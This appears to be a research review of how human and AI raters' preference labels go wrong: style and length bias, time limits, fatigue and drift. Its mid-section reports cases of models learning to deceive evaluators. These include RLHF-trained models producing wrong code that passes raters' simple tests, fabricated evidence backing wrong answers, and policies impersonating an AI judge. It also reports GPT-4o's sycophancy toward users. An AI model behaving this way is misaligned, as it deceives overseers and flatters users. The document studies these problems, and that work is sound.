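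### Length, layout and tone in public votes

The models Hosking and colleagues studied are old. More recent evidence comes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to fit a Bradley–Terry score for each model, then ranks the models by score.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) estimated how much presentation affected these votes. LMSYS, which ran the site at the time, added terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. It measured each difference relative to the two answers' total, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a large difference in length and 520 against 500 as a small one. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

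Length had a coefficient of 0.249 on LMSYS's normalised scale. For two otherwise evenly matched models, a difference of one unit gives the longer answer about a 56% chance of winning. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were all between 0.019 and 0.031. These effects are modest for a single vote, but the ranking changed considerably when LMSYS controlled for style. GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth to 11th and Grok-2-mini from sixth to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to tenth.

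The effect of length was the same in April 2025, even though the models had changed. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, reported a length coefficient of 0.238. The researchers also had a language model classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, though these figures don't control for differences in quality. When the researchers controlled for tone, emojis and the earlier style features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta had customised this version of Maverick to optimise for human preference.

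Longer answers also win more often outside Arena. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), people using a chat application occasionally compared two answers during an ordinary conversation. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time (some comparisons ended in ties). A few prolific voters can't explain this, since about 95% of the data came from people who made fewer than 20 comparisons each. After Scale AI controlled for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth.

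It's harder to say how much of this is error, because longer answers may be better, for instance when they show the reasoning behind a solution. When LMSYS controlled for formatting but not length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. Adding length reduced it to 0.031, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. In the same way, the coefficient for length may include the effect of any aspect of quality that the analysis left out. This is the same arithmetic that gave the rater a weight of a + b·ρ. If longer answers are usually better, a careful voter who checks everything could produce the same coefficient as a voter who judges only by length.

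Surface features also don't predict every preference dataset well on their own. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models to predict the labels in HH-RLHF. Models given only the text had an AUC below 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding length, toxicity, signs of refusal and similarity to the prompt raised the best score to 0.84, but each feature alone had only a weak effect.

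None of these analyses controlled for how confident an answer sounded, which is what Hosking and colleagues varied. The tone categories don't measure this, because a cheerful or neutral answer can be full of doubts or state falsehoods as fact.

### The agreeable GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

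The update described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their ratings probably amplified the problem.

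A thumbs-up rates one answer, while a preference label compares two, but both can go wrong in a similar way. Someone who asks about a business plan can see immediately that the reply is encouraging. Finding out whether the plan deserves encouragement takes longer, and some of the evidence won't exist until they try it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

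OpenAI also failed to catch the problem in testing. Before the release, it tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the model. The results were good, but if users overrate agreeable answers during training, they will probably overrate them in a test too. OpenAI's other evaluations also looked good, but none of those it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

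About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a shortage of feedback did not cause the sycophancy. But it is unclear how much the user ratings contributed to it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements of each change's effect. It also said that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

### Taste or oversight?

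People may like confident, friendly or well-formatted answers, and someone who chooses the friendlier of two equally accurate answers hasn't made an error. Headings make a long answer easier to use, and encouragement can be welcome even when it contains no information. LMSYS wrote that how a model says something matters to human preference, as well as what it says. This is why a is 0.2 rather than zero in the formula above.

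A vote shows only the total weight a rater puts on tone. A rater who values tone itself at 0.7, and sees no connection between tone and accuracy, gives the same labels as one who values it at 0.2 and also uses it to guess at accuracy.

To separate a taste for confident tone from a guess about accuracy, a researcher can rewrite an answer in a more confident tone without changing its claims, and tell raters that the claims are the same. Raters who aren't told may assume that the confident version is more accurate, but any preference that remains once they know is taste. In the example, the weight on tone would fall from 0.7 to 0.2, and the missing 0.5 would have been a guess about accuracy. The researcher can also show raters a reliable fact-check after they have chosen, and ask whether they want to change their answer.

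Questions with a correct answer also avoid the problem. Hosking and colleagues asked whether a response contained a factual error, which doesn't depend on whether the rater likes an authoritative tone. Their result is therefore good evidence that raters overlook errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji also used answers with known flaws, which they created deliberately, and reported a worrying bias in how evaluators rated factual errors.

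Another result from Hosking and colleagues suggests that raters also overlook errors when they give overall scores. Those scores tracked specific errors more closely when raters had first looked for them. If raters noticed errors but didn't care about them, a reminder to look shouldn't have made much difference. However, this test is less conclusive because raters who already disliked an answer may have reported more errors in it, as they did with the distractors.

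Some influences on votes are hard to explain as taste. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that voters favoured the answer on the left in comparisons that began within an ordinary chat. Scale AI found that people preferred answers that took longer to load, even after it controlled for length and formatting. It suggested that people might associate the wait with more careful thought, though slower models may also be better in ways it didn't measure.

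Comparing AI judges with people doesn't settle the question either. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tried this for Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. Two people each compared 30 pairs of responses and chose the Markdown version in 57% of their 60 verdicts. Four of five AI judges chose it between 17 and 40 percentage points more often, which the paper counts as bias because human readers don't share the preference. With so few verdicts, the human figure is compatible with no preference. Defining bias this way also misses any bias that people and AI judges share, such as trusting a confident tone.

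In July 2026, Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with a separate measure of whether the models' claims are correct. Arena explained that votes may not always reflect whether claims are true, because checking them by hand is slow. Arena has to decide how much weight to give accuracy in this ranking. It can't simply infer the weight from the votes, because a voter who missed an error hasn't shown how much they would have minded it.

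## Checking answers and programs under a time limit

Checking claims by hand is slow, and paid raters of AI outputs often work under a time limit. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a *Guardian* interview with a rater for Google's Gemini whose time per task fell from 30 minutes to 15 after six months. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words. Raters of Bard, Gemini's predecessor, sometimes had as little as three minutes, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

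A time limit may cause raters to miss errors that they would otherwise have caught. A system trained on their judgements may then learn to make the kinds of errors that hurried raters miss. The evidence for the first effect is much stronger than for the second.

### What readers miss in 45 seconds

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY*, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. They compared hurried and unhurried readers on the same questions. Five hurried readers tried each question, with 40 seconds to skim or search the passage and five more seconds to pick one of four answers. Most of the five chose wrongly on half of the 6,737 questions.

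On a sample of 367 questions, the majority answer of three other readers, who had no time limit, was correct 93.5% of the time. It was still correct 89.1% of the time on the questions that the hurried readers got wrong, so people with enough time could usually answer those questions.

The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, because the question writers earned a bonus for each question that hurried readers got wrong and unhurried readers got right. The "correct" answers also came from a majority vote of unhurried readers, which makes it easier for other unhurried readers to match them.

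### Three minutes for an answer, ten for a program

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people more time to judge a language model's outputs from before and after RLHF. The raters judged one output at a time, so their verdicts aren't preference labels, but they require the same checking.

For the question-answering task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. After a training round they kept 35, dropping people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model said. For the programming task they hired 20 students, mainly from computer science and electronic engineering, and kept ten. Some of the rejected students had been careless, and some had submitted evaluations that read like ChatGPT's.

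The questions came from QuALITY, with the answer options cut to the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model picked an option and argued for it. The rater saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Finishing the passage in that time would require reading about 1,300 words a minute, so raters had to skim.

The programs came from APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. (A unit test runs the program on one input and checks the output.) A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. Raters had ten minutes and could run the program on their own inputs, but they didn't see the APPS tests.

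Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions from each dataset and had raters judge the outputs of both versions of the model. The raters didn't know which version they were judging, and none of them saw the same question twice.

Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on an answer and $1.50 for an incorrect one. For programs, they earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for an incorrect one. At 75% confidence they earned $4 if correct and $2 if not, and "unsure" earned them $2. A rater would therefore earn the most on average by claiming full confidence whenever their chance of being right was above one in six. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage raters from answering "unsure", and they warn against reading the confidence levels as true probabilities.

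### Two simple tests

In a pilot study, raters often checked programs by running a few tests of their own, an average of 2.4 per program, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. They also scanned the code for lines that might crash on unusual inputs. Both methods are sensible uses of ten minutes and catch carelessly written programs.

Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule to imitate the raters. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that the most programs from the original model passed.

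This rule's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another. The correlation between the verdicts and actual correctness was only 0.49, so the two easy tests were a better predictor of a rater's verdict than whether the program worked.

For the question-answering task, the researchers tried two reward models. The "task-specific" one learned from people's evaluations of arguments about QuALITY questions, collected in an earlier experiment with no time limit. The "general" one learned from Chatbot Arena votes. So only the programming reward imitated how raters check work under the experiment's time limit.

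### More approval, same accuracy

Llama 2 answered the questions and DeepSeek-Coder wrote the programs. Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters each. The table shows how the raters' verdicts changed after RLHF.

| | Answers, task-specific reward | Answers, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
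| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Raters who made more errors after RLHF | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Raters approved more outputs after RLHF, but correctness barely improved. With the general reward model, correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which reproduces the result. Lack of effort doesn't explain the raters' extra errors. They used their full three minutes on answers from both versions of the model. On programs written after RLHF, they spent slightly longer (558 seconds against 540) and ran slightly more tests.

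The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters approve, is the most informative measure here. The overall error rate also counts correct outputs that raters reject, and Wen and colleagues scored "unsure" as a rejection, so a rater who admitted to not knowing was marked wrong whenever the output was correct. They also calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions had got wrong, roughly 100 per comparison, so a change in the mix of correct and incorrect outputs can't have caused the increase. False positives are also the errors that training can exploit, because a system can collect reward for wrong outputs that raters approve.

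Raters might simply have become more lenient, in which case they would also have approved more correct programs. The published figures make this unlikely. Suppose that correctness stayed exactly the same. Let x be the increase in approved wrong programs and y the increase in approved correct ones, both as a percentage of all programs. Approval rose by 14.3 points, so

x + y = 14.3

Approving another wrong program adds an error, while approving another correct one removes an error. The error rate rose by 14.4 points, so

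x − y = 14.4

This gives x ≈ 14.35 and y ≈ −0.05, so almost all the extra approval went to programs that didn't work. The same calculation for the task-specific reward on questions gives 10.8 points more approval for wrong answers and 4.8 points less for right ones.

### How the wrong programs got through

In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, a rater wrote four tests for a program produced after RLHF. The program passed all four and the rater was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The rater's tests were simple, like the two that had determined the reward. If the rater had instead drawn four tests at random from a large set with that pass rate, the program would have passed all four about one time in 200 (0.268⁴ ≈ 0.005). If other raters also favour simple tests, the error is systematic, even though each works alone and chooses different inputs.

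The wrong programs had also become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters relied on testing instead. They contained fewer of the lines that raters had learned to look for, such as those that read past the end of a list. In another pair of wrong programs, the original model's version passed 58.3% of the APPS tests and the later version passed 26.8%, but only the later version passed the rater's checks.

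On the questions, both versions made up evidence. The original model's made-up evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments sometimes switched to supporting a different answer halfway through. After RLHF, the arguments supported one answer throughout, and the fabricated quotations and statistics seemed to back it up. A rater with three minutes could search the passage for a suspicious quotation, but the model also selected genuine sentences that appeared to support the wrong answer, and a search would only confirm that those sentences were in the passage.

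### Is the flawed reward to blame?

Wen and colleagues tested this by training the models on actual correctness instead and having raters judge the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the flawed rewards. This suggests the models became more misleading because of what the rewards failed to check, not as a side effect of reinforcement learning in general.

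Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't guarantee that people can check its output. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model on school maths problems and rewarded it only for the right final answer. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. No human labels went into that reward, so a decline in raters' accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to exploit them. The drop in overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the contractors approved more bad solutions or rejected more good ones.

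Another part of their experiment is closer to the second claim. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model for wrong solutions that could convince a small AI verifier. Over successive rounds, as the verifier got better at catching mistakes, the flaws became subtler, and the contractors also became worse at spotting them. Fooling a small model and fooling a hurried person seem to take similar skills. (The researchers warn that this human study was a pilot with some design flaws.)

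### The missing passage

The question-answering half of Wen and colleagues' experiment has a serious problem. Their list of training inputs includes the question and the answer options but not the passage. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found from the code that the model did receive the beginning of each passage, cut off after 482 tokens, but that the reward models received none of it.

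GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened training passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The model answering the questions could therefore only guess on most of them, and the reward model couldn't tell a good guess from a bad one, though it could still reward an argument for sounding plausible. Even before RLHF, the answering model chose option B 88.5% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the whole passage. This required a model that could read longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before it answered and rewrote the reward model's instructions. This time accuracy rose to over 70% during training.

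They also tried the new model and instructions with the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it doesn't fully explain why training lowered accuracy. The older model or the original instructions must also have contributed.

Wen and colleagues replied that they left out the passage on purpose, to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long article. They added that many developers shorten inputs to save computing power. The first argument is reasonable up to a point, but their own raters had the passage and were right more often than not before RLHF. A reward model that can't see the passage is less like someone who skims it than like the rater who never sees the deleted error message. The paper had also presented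 its training setup as standard practice, but a developer who wanted correct answers would avoid hiding the evidence from both models.

The repeat experiment covered only one of the two reward models and used no human raters, so it doesn't show whether people would have approved fewer wrong answers. The original human results still show that people with three minutes and the full passage will approve around two thirds of wrong answers if the arguments are convincing enough, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such arguments.

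The programming result holds up better. Chandna and colleagues found that training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But the reward came from running real tests, and they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. They didn't repeat this part of the experiment, which also relied on ten raters (p = 0.049) and a reward based on only two easy tests. A developer who ran more or harder tests would presumably see a smaller effect.

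### Newer models, but no human judges

The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, released in 2023, had limited ability to solve these problems honestly. For a stronger model, being right might be easier than being persuasive, but such a model might also be better at persuasion.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Accuracy rose to about 73%, then fell as training continued, while the reward kept rising and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge saw the full problem and solution, so a missing passage doesn't explain its errors. Its written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

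Kenton and colleagues also stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. This was the closest condition in their study to a time limit, and the model learned to exploit this judge sooner. Training the same model to criticise solutions as well as write them slowed the decline. The problem appeared faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions, as in preference labelling, than when it judged one solution at a time.

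These results support the general mechanism but may not transfer to people. By 60% of the way through training, almost all the model's solutions included commentary that impersonated the judge or another participant. A human rater, even one with only three minutes, would probably find that odd.

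## Nine million crowd labels: does accuracy fall with long work?

Raters do many tasks in a row, and fatigue may make them less careful. Someone who checks the first answer of the day closely may skim the fiftieth, even with the same three-minute limit for each. The largest study of this question found almost no decline in accuracy, although the way it measured time could hide one.

### Why accuracy should fall

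In *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), Hata, Krishna and colleagues expected to find fatigue. They cite research, going back to a 1937 report on boredom in repetitive work, that links long stretches of the same task to slower reactions, lower output and poorer decisions. A 1980 US Air Force study found that airmen's thinking and physical condition kept worsening during long compulsory shifts. Breaks may help less than people expect, because workers misjudge how much rest they need and start again before they have recovered.

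Later evidence from radiology is mixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% early in the morning and 71.7% late in the morning. Tiredness could explain the difference, but so could a lower threshold for flagging scans, which would lead radiologists to clear fewer healthy cases but may also help them catch more cancers.

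Another study they cite compared 117,402 preliminary reports by trainee radiologists with the final versions that senior staff had reviewed. The two versions grew less alike over the working day, apart from a recovery around lunch that was weaker towards the end of the week. That looks more like fatigue, although the similarity between reports doesn't directly measure diagnostic accuracy.

Raters can also put in less effort without being tired. Satisficing, a term from Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality, means doing just enough for the work to be accepted. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) notes that survey researchers have documented the shortcuts people take to make a questionnaire less of a burden. Paid raters have a similar incentive and learn with experience how little the employer checks, so satisficing should also increase with time on the job.

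### Almost no change over a career

Hata and colleagues looked for both effects in records from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. The workers had helped build Visual Genome, a large collection of labelled images. Some wrote short descriptions of parts of an image, some wrote questions and answers about an image, and some checked whether a question and answer fitted the image. All lived in the United States and earned about $6 an hour.

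| | Descriptions | Questions and answers | Verifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 5.4 million | 0.8 million | 2.5 million |
| Workers | 2,674 | 2,179 | 3,913 |
| Months of work | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Workers with at least 100 tasks | 657 | 128 | 177 |
| Their average accuracy at the start | 97.9% | 88.4% | 88.1% |
| Their average accuracy at the end | 96.6% | 87.5% | 89.0% |

Nobody had correct answers for this many labels, so the researchers used majority votes to judge accuracy. A description or an answer counted as correct if most of the workers who checked it accepted it, and a verification counted as correct if it matched the majority. The researchers checked 1,000 items themselves and agreed with the majority on 98.2%. When new workers voted on 15,000 items six months later, they reached the same decision 99.3% of the time. Majority votes can hide an error that everyone makes, but they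 probably didn't hide much fatigue here, because the voters were presumably at different points in their own careers. A worker whose accuracy had declined would have disagreed with the majority more often.

Hata and colleagues treat the changes in accuracy as insignificant. This is a little generous for descriptions, where accuracy fell by only 1.3 points but the average error rate rose by more than half, from 2.1% to 3.4%. The error rate for questions rose only from 11.6% to 12.5%, and accuracy on verifications improved. The time per verification also fell from 4.5 seconds to less than 3.4, which the researchers attribute to practice.

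About 7% of the people writing descriptions and 2% of those writing questions satisficed, eventually repeating phrases that would suit almost any image. Their accuracy didn't fall, because the phrases were true. The researchers noticed the repetition only because they also measured how varied the writing was. A preference label contains no writing to measure, so a choice between two answers looks the same whether the rater spent ten seconds or ten minutes on it.

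### Raising the bar to 96%

Workers might be consistent because they have settled on whatever quality the employer will accept. To test this, Hata and colleagues gave 1,134 workers a series of verification tasks and varied the standard for acceptance. Each task had 58 pairs of images and descriptions, including three attention checks, whose answers the researchers already knew. A worker's rating was the share of their last 30 attention checks that they got right. Some workers needed a rating of 96% to be sure their work would be accepted, and others needed only 70%. Only some workers in each group could see their rating.

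Workers who could see their rating averaged 93.6% accuracy when they needed only 70%, and 95.2% when they needed 96%. Neither the threshold nor its visibility had a significant effect on accuracy, but they did affect who stayed. Of the 267 workers who needed 96% and could see their rating, 200 stopped working once it fell below that level. Almost everyone in the 70% group who could see theirs carried on. It seems workers didn't adjust their effort to the standard, and left if their usual effort wasn't enough.

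However, the attention checks were deliberately obvious. One paired a picture of a woman in a white dress with the description "A very tall sailboat". A worker could have rushed through the other 55 pairs and still passed, so the experiment is better evidence that people kept looking at the images than that they kept looking carefully. It is also weak evidence about fatigue, because workers averaged about ten tasks each, or roughly 40 minutes of work.

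Hata and colleagues then used workers' average accuracy on their first five tasks to predict their accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks. For workers who did at least 200 question-writing tasks, the predictions were off by 3.4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.9 points when guessing the overall average of 87.8% for everyone. The researchers recommend that employers identify good workers early and then check them less.

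### What a career average hides

The accuracy figures cover only people who completed at least 100 tasks, which took between five and seven hours, so they leave out anyone who tired quickly and quit. The people included made up a quarter of those who wrote descriptions and about one in 20 of those who did the other tasks. Leaving out the rest is less of a problem for a developer than for a psychologist, because the people who stayed produced most of the labels (94.5% of the descriptions and about two thirds of the verifications). But they could stop whenever they liked and had two and a half hours to finish a four-minute description task, while a contractor with a shift or quota has less freedom.

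The bigger problem is that the analysis can't show how accuracy changes within a day, because Hata and colleagues measured time as the share of a worker's total tasks completed so far. For someone who did 400 tasks, the halfway point is the 200th, whether they reached it early in the morning or at the end of a long night.

Suppose a worker always labels for three hours at a stretch and is right 95% of the time in the first hour, 90% in the second and 85% in the third. After 20 such sessions, their average accuracy is 90% in the early sessions, 90% in the middle and 90% at the end. A graph of their career is flat, yet the labels from the third hour contain three times as many errors as those from the first. (The prediction result puts a loose limit on this. Five tasks take about 20 minutes, so they would catch this worker while fresh and overestimate their later average by five points. The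 actual error averaged 3.4 points, though some workers were also improving with practice.)

Other long projects have been less stable. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), for example, agreement between raters fell from batch to batch.

### Two hundred images in one sitting

CIFAR-10H, a dataset from 2019, records each worker's answers in the order they gave them. The 2,571 online workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks, with ten attention checks mixed in. On average, they were right 94.9% of the time.

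Mou and colleagues compared each worker's first 100 answers with their last 100. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for 18 of the 2,571 workers (0.7%). Chance alone is unlikely to explain this many. If every worker had been right 95% of the time throughout, only one or two would show such a large fall, although less accurate workers' scores vary more. Harder images don't explain the falls either, because other workers remained accurate on the same images.

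Mou and colleagues modeled simulated experts on three of the 18 workers, whom they chose because their accuracy changed in distinct ways. These workers illustrate what can happen and aren't typical. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images before their accuracy collapsed. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy between roughly the 100th and 120th images, then recovered completely. The third improved at first, stayed close to perfect for most of the session, and declined in the second half before partly recovering.

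The worker whose accuracy collapsed got only six of the ten attention checks right, below the dataset's 75% cutoff, so a routine filter would have removed those labels. But nine of the 18 workers passed, including the one with the sudden lapse, who got nine checks right. Checking good workers less can also miss a later decline, since the worker whose accuracy collapsed would have passed any test based on the first 100 images.

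Steep falls in accuracy therefore seem rare in short sessions of easy work. Counting them can't reveal a smaller decline that affects everyone, since a loss of two points per worker is below the ten-point threshold. The count also can't show why a worker's accuracy fell. At a few seconds per image, 200 images take well under an hour, so someone who stops trying after 120 may be bored or in a hurry to get paid rather than tired.

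### Comparing long answers

Comparing the outputs of language models is much slower. In a study by CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, raters took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long responses, about 100 times as long as one of the image verifications. At that rate, a rater could make fewer than 70 such choices in an eight-hour day. The raters had to read a difficult question and both responses carefully, and even then they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.47).

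No one appears to have reliably measured whether raters become less accurate at this work over a session. Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no such measurement for reinforcement learning, and more recent studies have come close to measuring it but have not done so.

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers each compared 60 pairs of stories. For each pair, they read about 900 words and made six judgements. The median time per pair was 5.2 minutes, so the whole job took around five hours. The readers' pace remained stable. Afterwards, four said they hadn't felt tired. Of the three who had, one said tiredness would have changed their answers and two said it might have. This is mildly reassuring, but a tired reader can spend as long on a page as a fresh one. The stories also had no correct ranking, so the study couldn't measure accuracy.

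Other studies have found signs of lapses without showing when in a session they happened. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), hired raters took an average of 150 seconds per evaluation, and two raters' scores differed by more than two points in 8.4% of cases. Often one of the two had given several responses the same score very quickly, or had taken more than 1,000 seconds. The paper suggests that these raters may have been negligent or lost concentration. People labelling conversations in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) began to show signs of fatigue after an hour, though this doesn't necessarily mean they made errors.

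Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour when raters chose the better response, by 0.06 when they used a five-point scale, and by 0.03 when they used Du's method. It would be unwise to rely on these figures, because each group had only five raters and the paper never defines quality. If 0.08 meant eight percentage points of accuracy, a rater who started at 90% would fall to 50%, no better than guessing, after five hours, which seems implausible.

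Researchers therefore have to plan for fatigue without knowing how large its effect is. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) limited each coding task to 20 texts to reduce fatigue. A simulation in *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) assumed that fatigue worsened performance by 2% in some runs and 4% in others.

The effect of fatigue also depends on what tired raters do instead of reading carefully. The rater in the earlier example checks 30% of pairs and otherwise picks the more confident answer, and is wrong on about 20% of pairs. If they get tired and stop checking, their error rate rises to 28%, and all the extra errors favour confident answers. If they instead guess at random on just over a quarter of pairs, their error rate also reaches 28%, but the extra errors go in both directions and average out. The crowd-work studies can't show which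 habit is more common, because their tasks had no cue like a confident tone for raters to fall back on.

Developers could probably find out from their own records. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that preference datasets usually leave out breaks, workload and time on task, and don't reliably identify the rater. Their main concern is strain shared by a whole workforce, but recording this information would also help measure ordinary tiredness. With rater identities and timestamps, a researcher could reconstruct each session and test whether choices change as it goes on, after allowing for differences in the prompts. To measure accuracy, the developer would also need to place pairs with known answers at random points in the session. These pairs would have to be hard enough that a rater who had stopped reading carefully would get them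 wrong.

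## A labelling campaign whose agreement fell: drift in raters' standards

Preference datasets rarely record who gave each label and when, but some other labelling projects do. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* describes one in which three people labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language spoken mainly in South Africa and Botswana. They agreed closely at first and much less by the end.

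The raters were undergraduates studying African languages and native speakers of Setswana. They marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After practising on 65 tweets and discussing their disagreements, they worked through seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May. Sentiment labelling differs from preference labelling, but both require a rater to apply the same standard for weeks.

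### From 94% agreement to 68%

The researchers used a version of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance. With five labels, chance agreement is 20%, so

kappa = (observed agreement − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2)

Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, which means two raters gave a tweet the same label about 94% of the time at the start and 68% at the end. The steepest fall was from 0.82 in the fourth batch to 0.64 in the fifth. Kappa for the whole dataset was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" by a common convention but does not show the decline.

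In most disagreements, one rater chose negative and another neutral (1,448 cases, compared with 420 for positive and neutral). The guidelines said that a factual statement about a bad event is neutral and that explicitly critical language is negative, but much Setswana political commentary is indirect or ironic. Label drift may occur when a rater who has read hundreds of angry tweets starts to count mild complaints as neutral.

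The paper isn't consistent about whether this boundary moved. Its results section says confusion between negative and neutral grew in the later batches, but its discussion says this confusion was stable and the decline in agreement came from all pairs of labels.

### Longer runs of the same label

The researchers also looked for signs that raters were repeating labels without thinking, which they call autopilot. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in the practice batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. Two raters also produced more runs of five or more identical labels from the fifth batch onwards, when agreement was lowest. The researchers conclude that the raters had become less engaged.

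However, some runs occur by chance. If labels come in random order, the average run length is about 1 / (1 − Σp²), where each p is the share of one label. The final dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.6. If a rater starts labelling borderline tweets neutral instead of negative, until 60% of their labels are neutral and 25% are negative, their average run rises to 1.8, even if they read every tweet carefully. Longer runs can therefore result from drift as well as inattention. Comparing each rater's runs with the number expected from their own mix of labels would help to distinguish drift from inattention.

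Raters worked faster over time, but this doesn't seem to explain the decline in agreement. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the practice batch to under nine by the sixth batch, but the largest speed-up came between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Raters were also no faster on the tweets they disagreed about.

Tweet length made little difference either. Kappa was 0.77 for the shortest tweets and 0.73 for the longest. It was also the same whether or not software had identified Setswana as the most likely language. The researchers take this as evidence that harder tweets didn't cause the fall in agreement, but neither measure captures irony, which they say makes the boundary between negative and neutral difficult. Unless someone shuffled the tweets before dividing them into batches, the later batches may have contained more ironic commentary.

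### Near-perfect agreement within a minute

The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last rater's label for the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The researchers suggest that people who label a tweet at about the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. They recommend giving raters a short time to label each batch, such as 48 hours, or having them work in shared online sessions.

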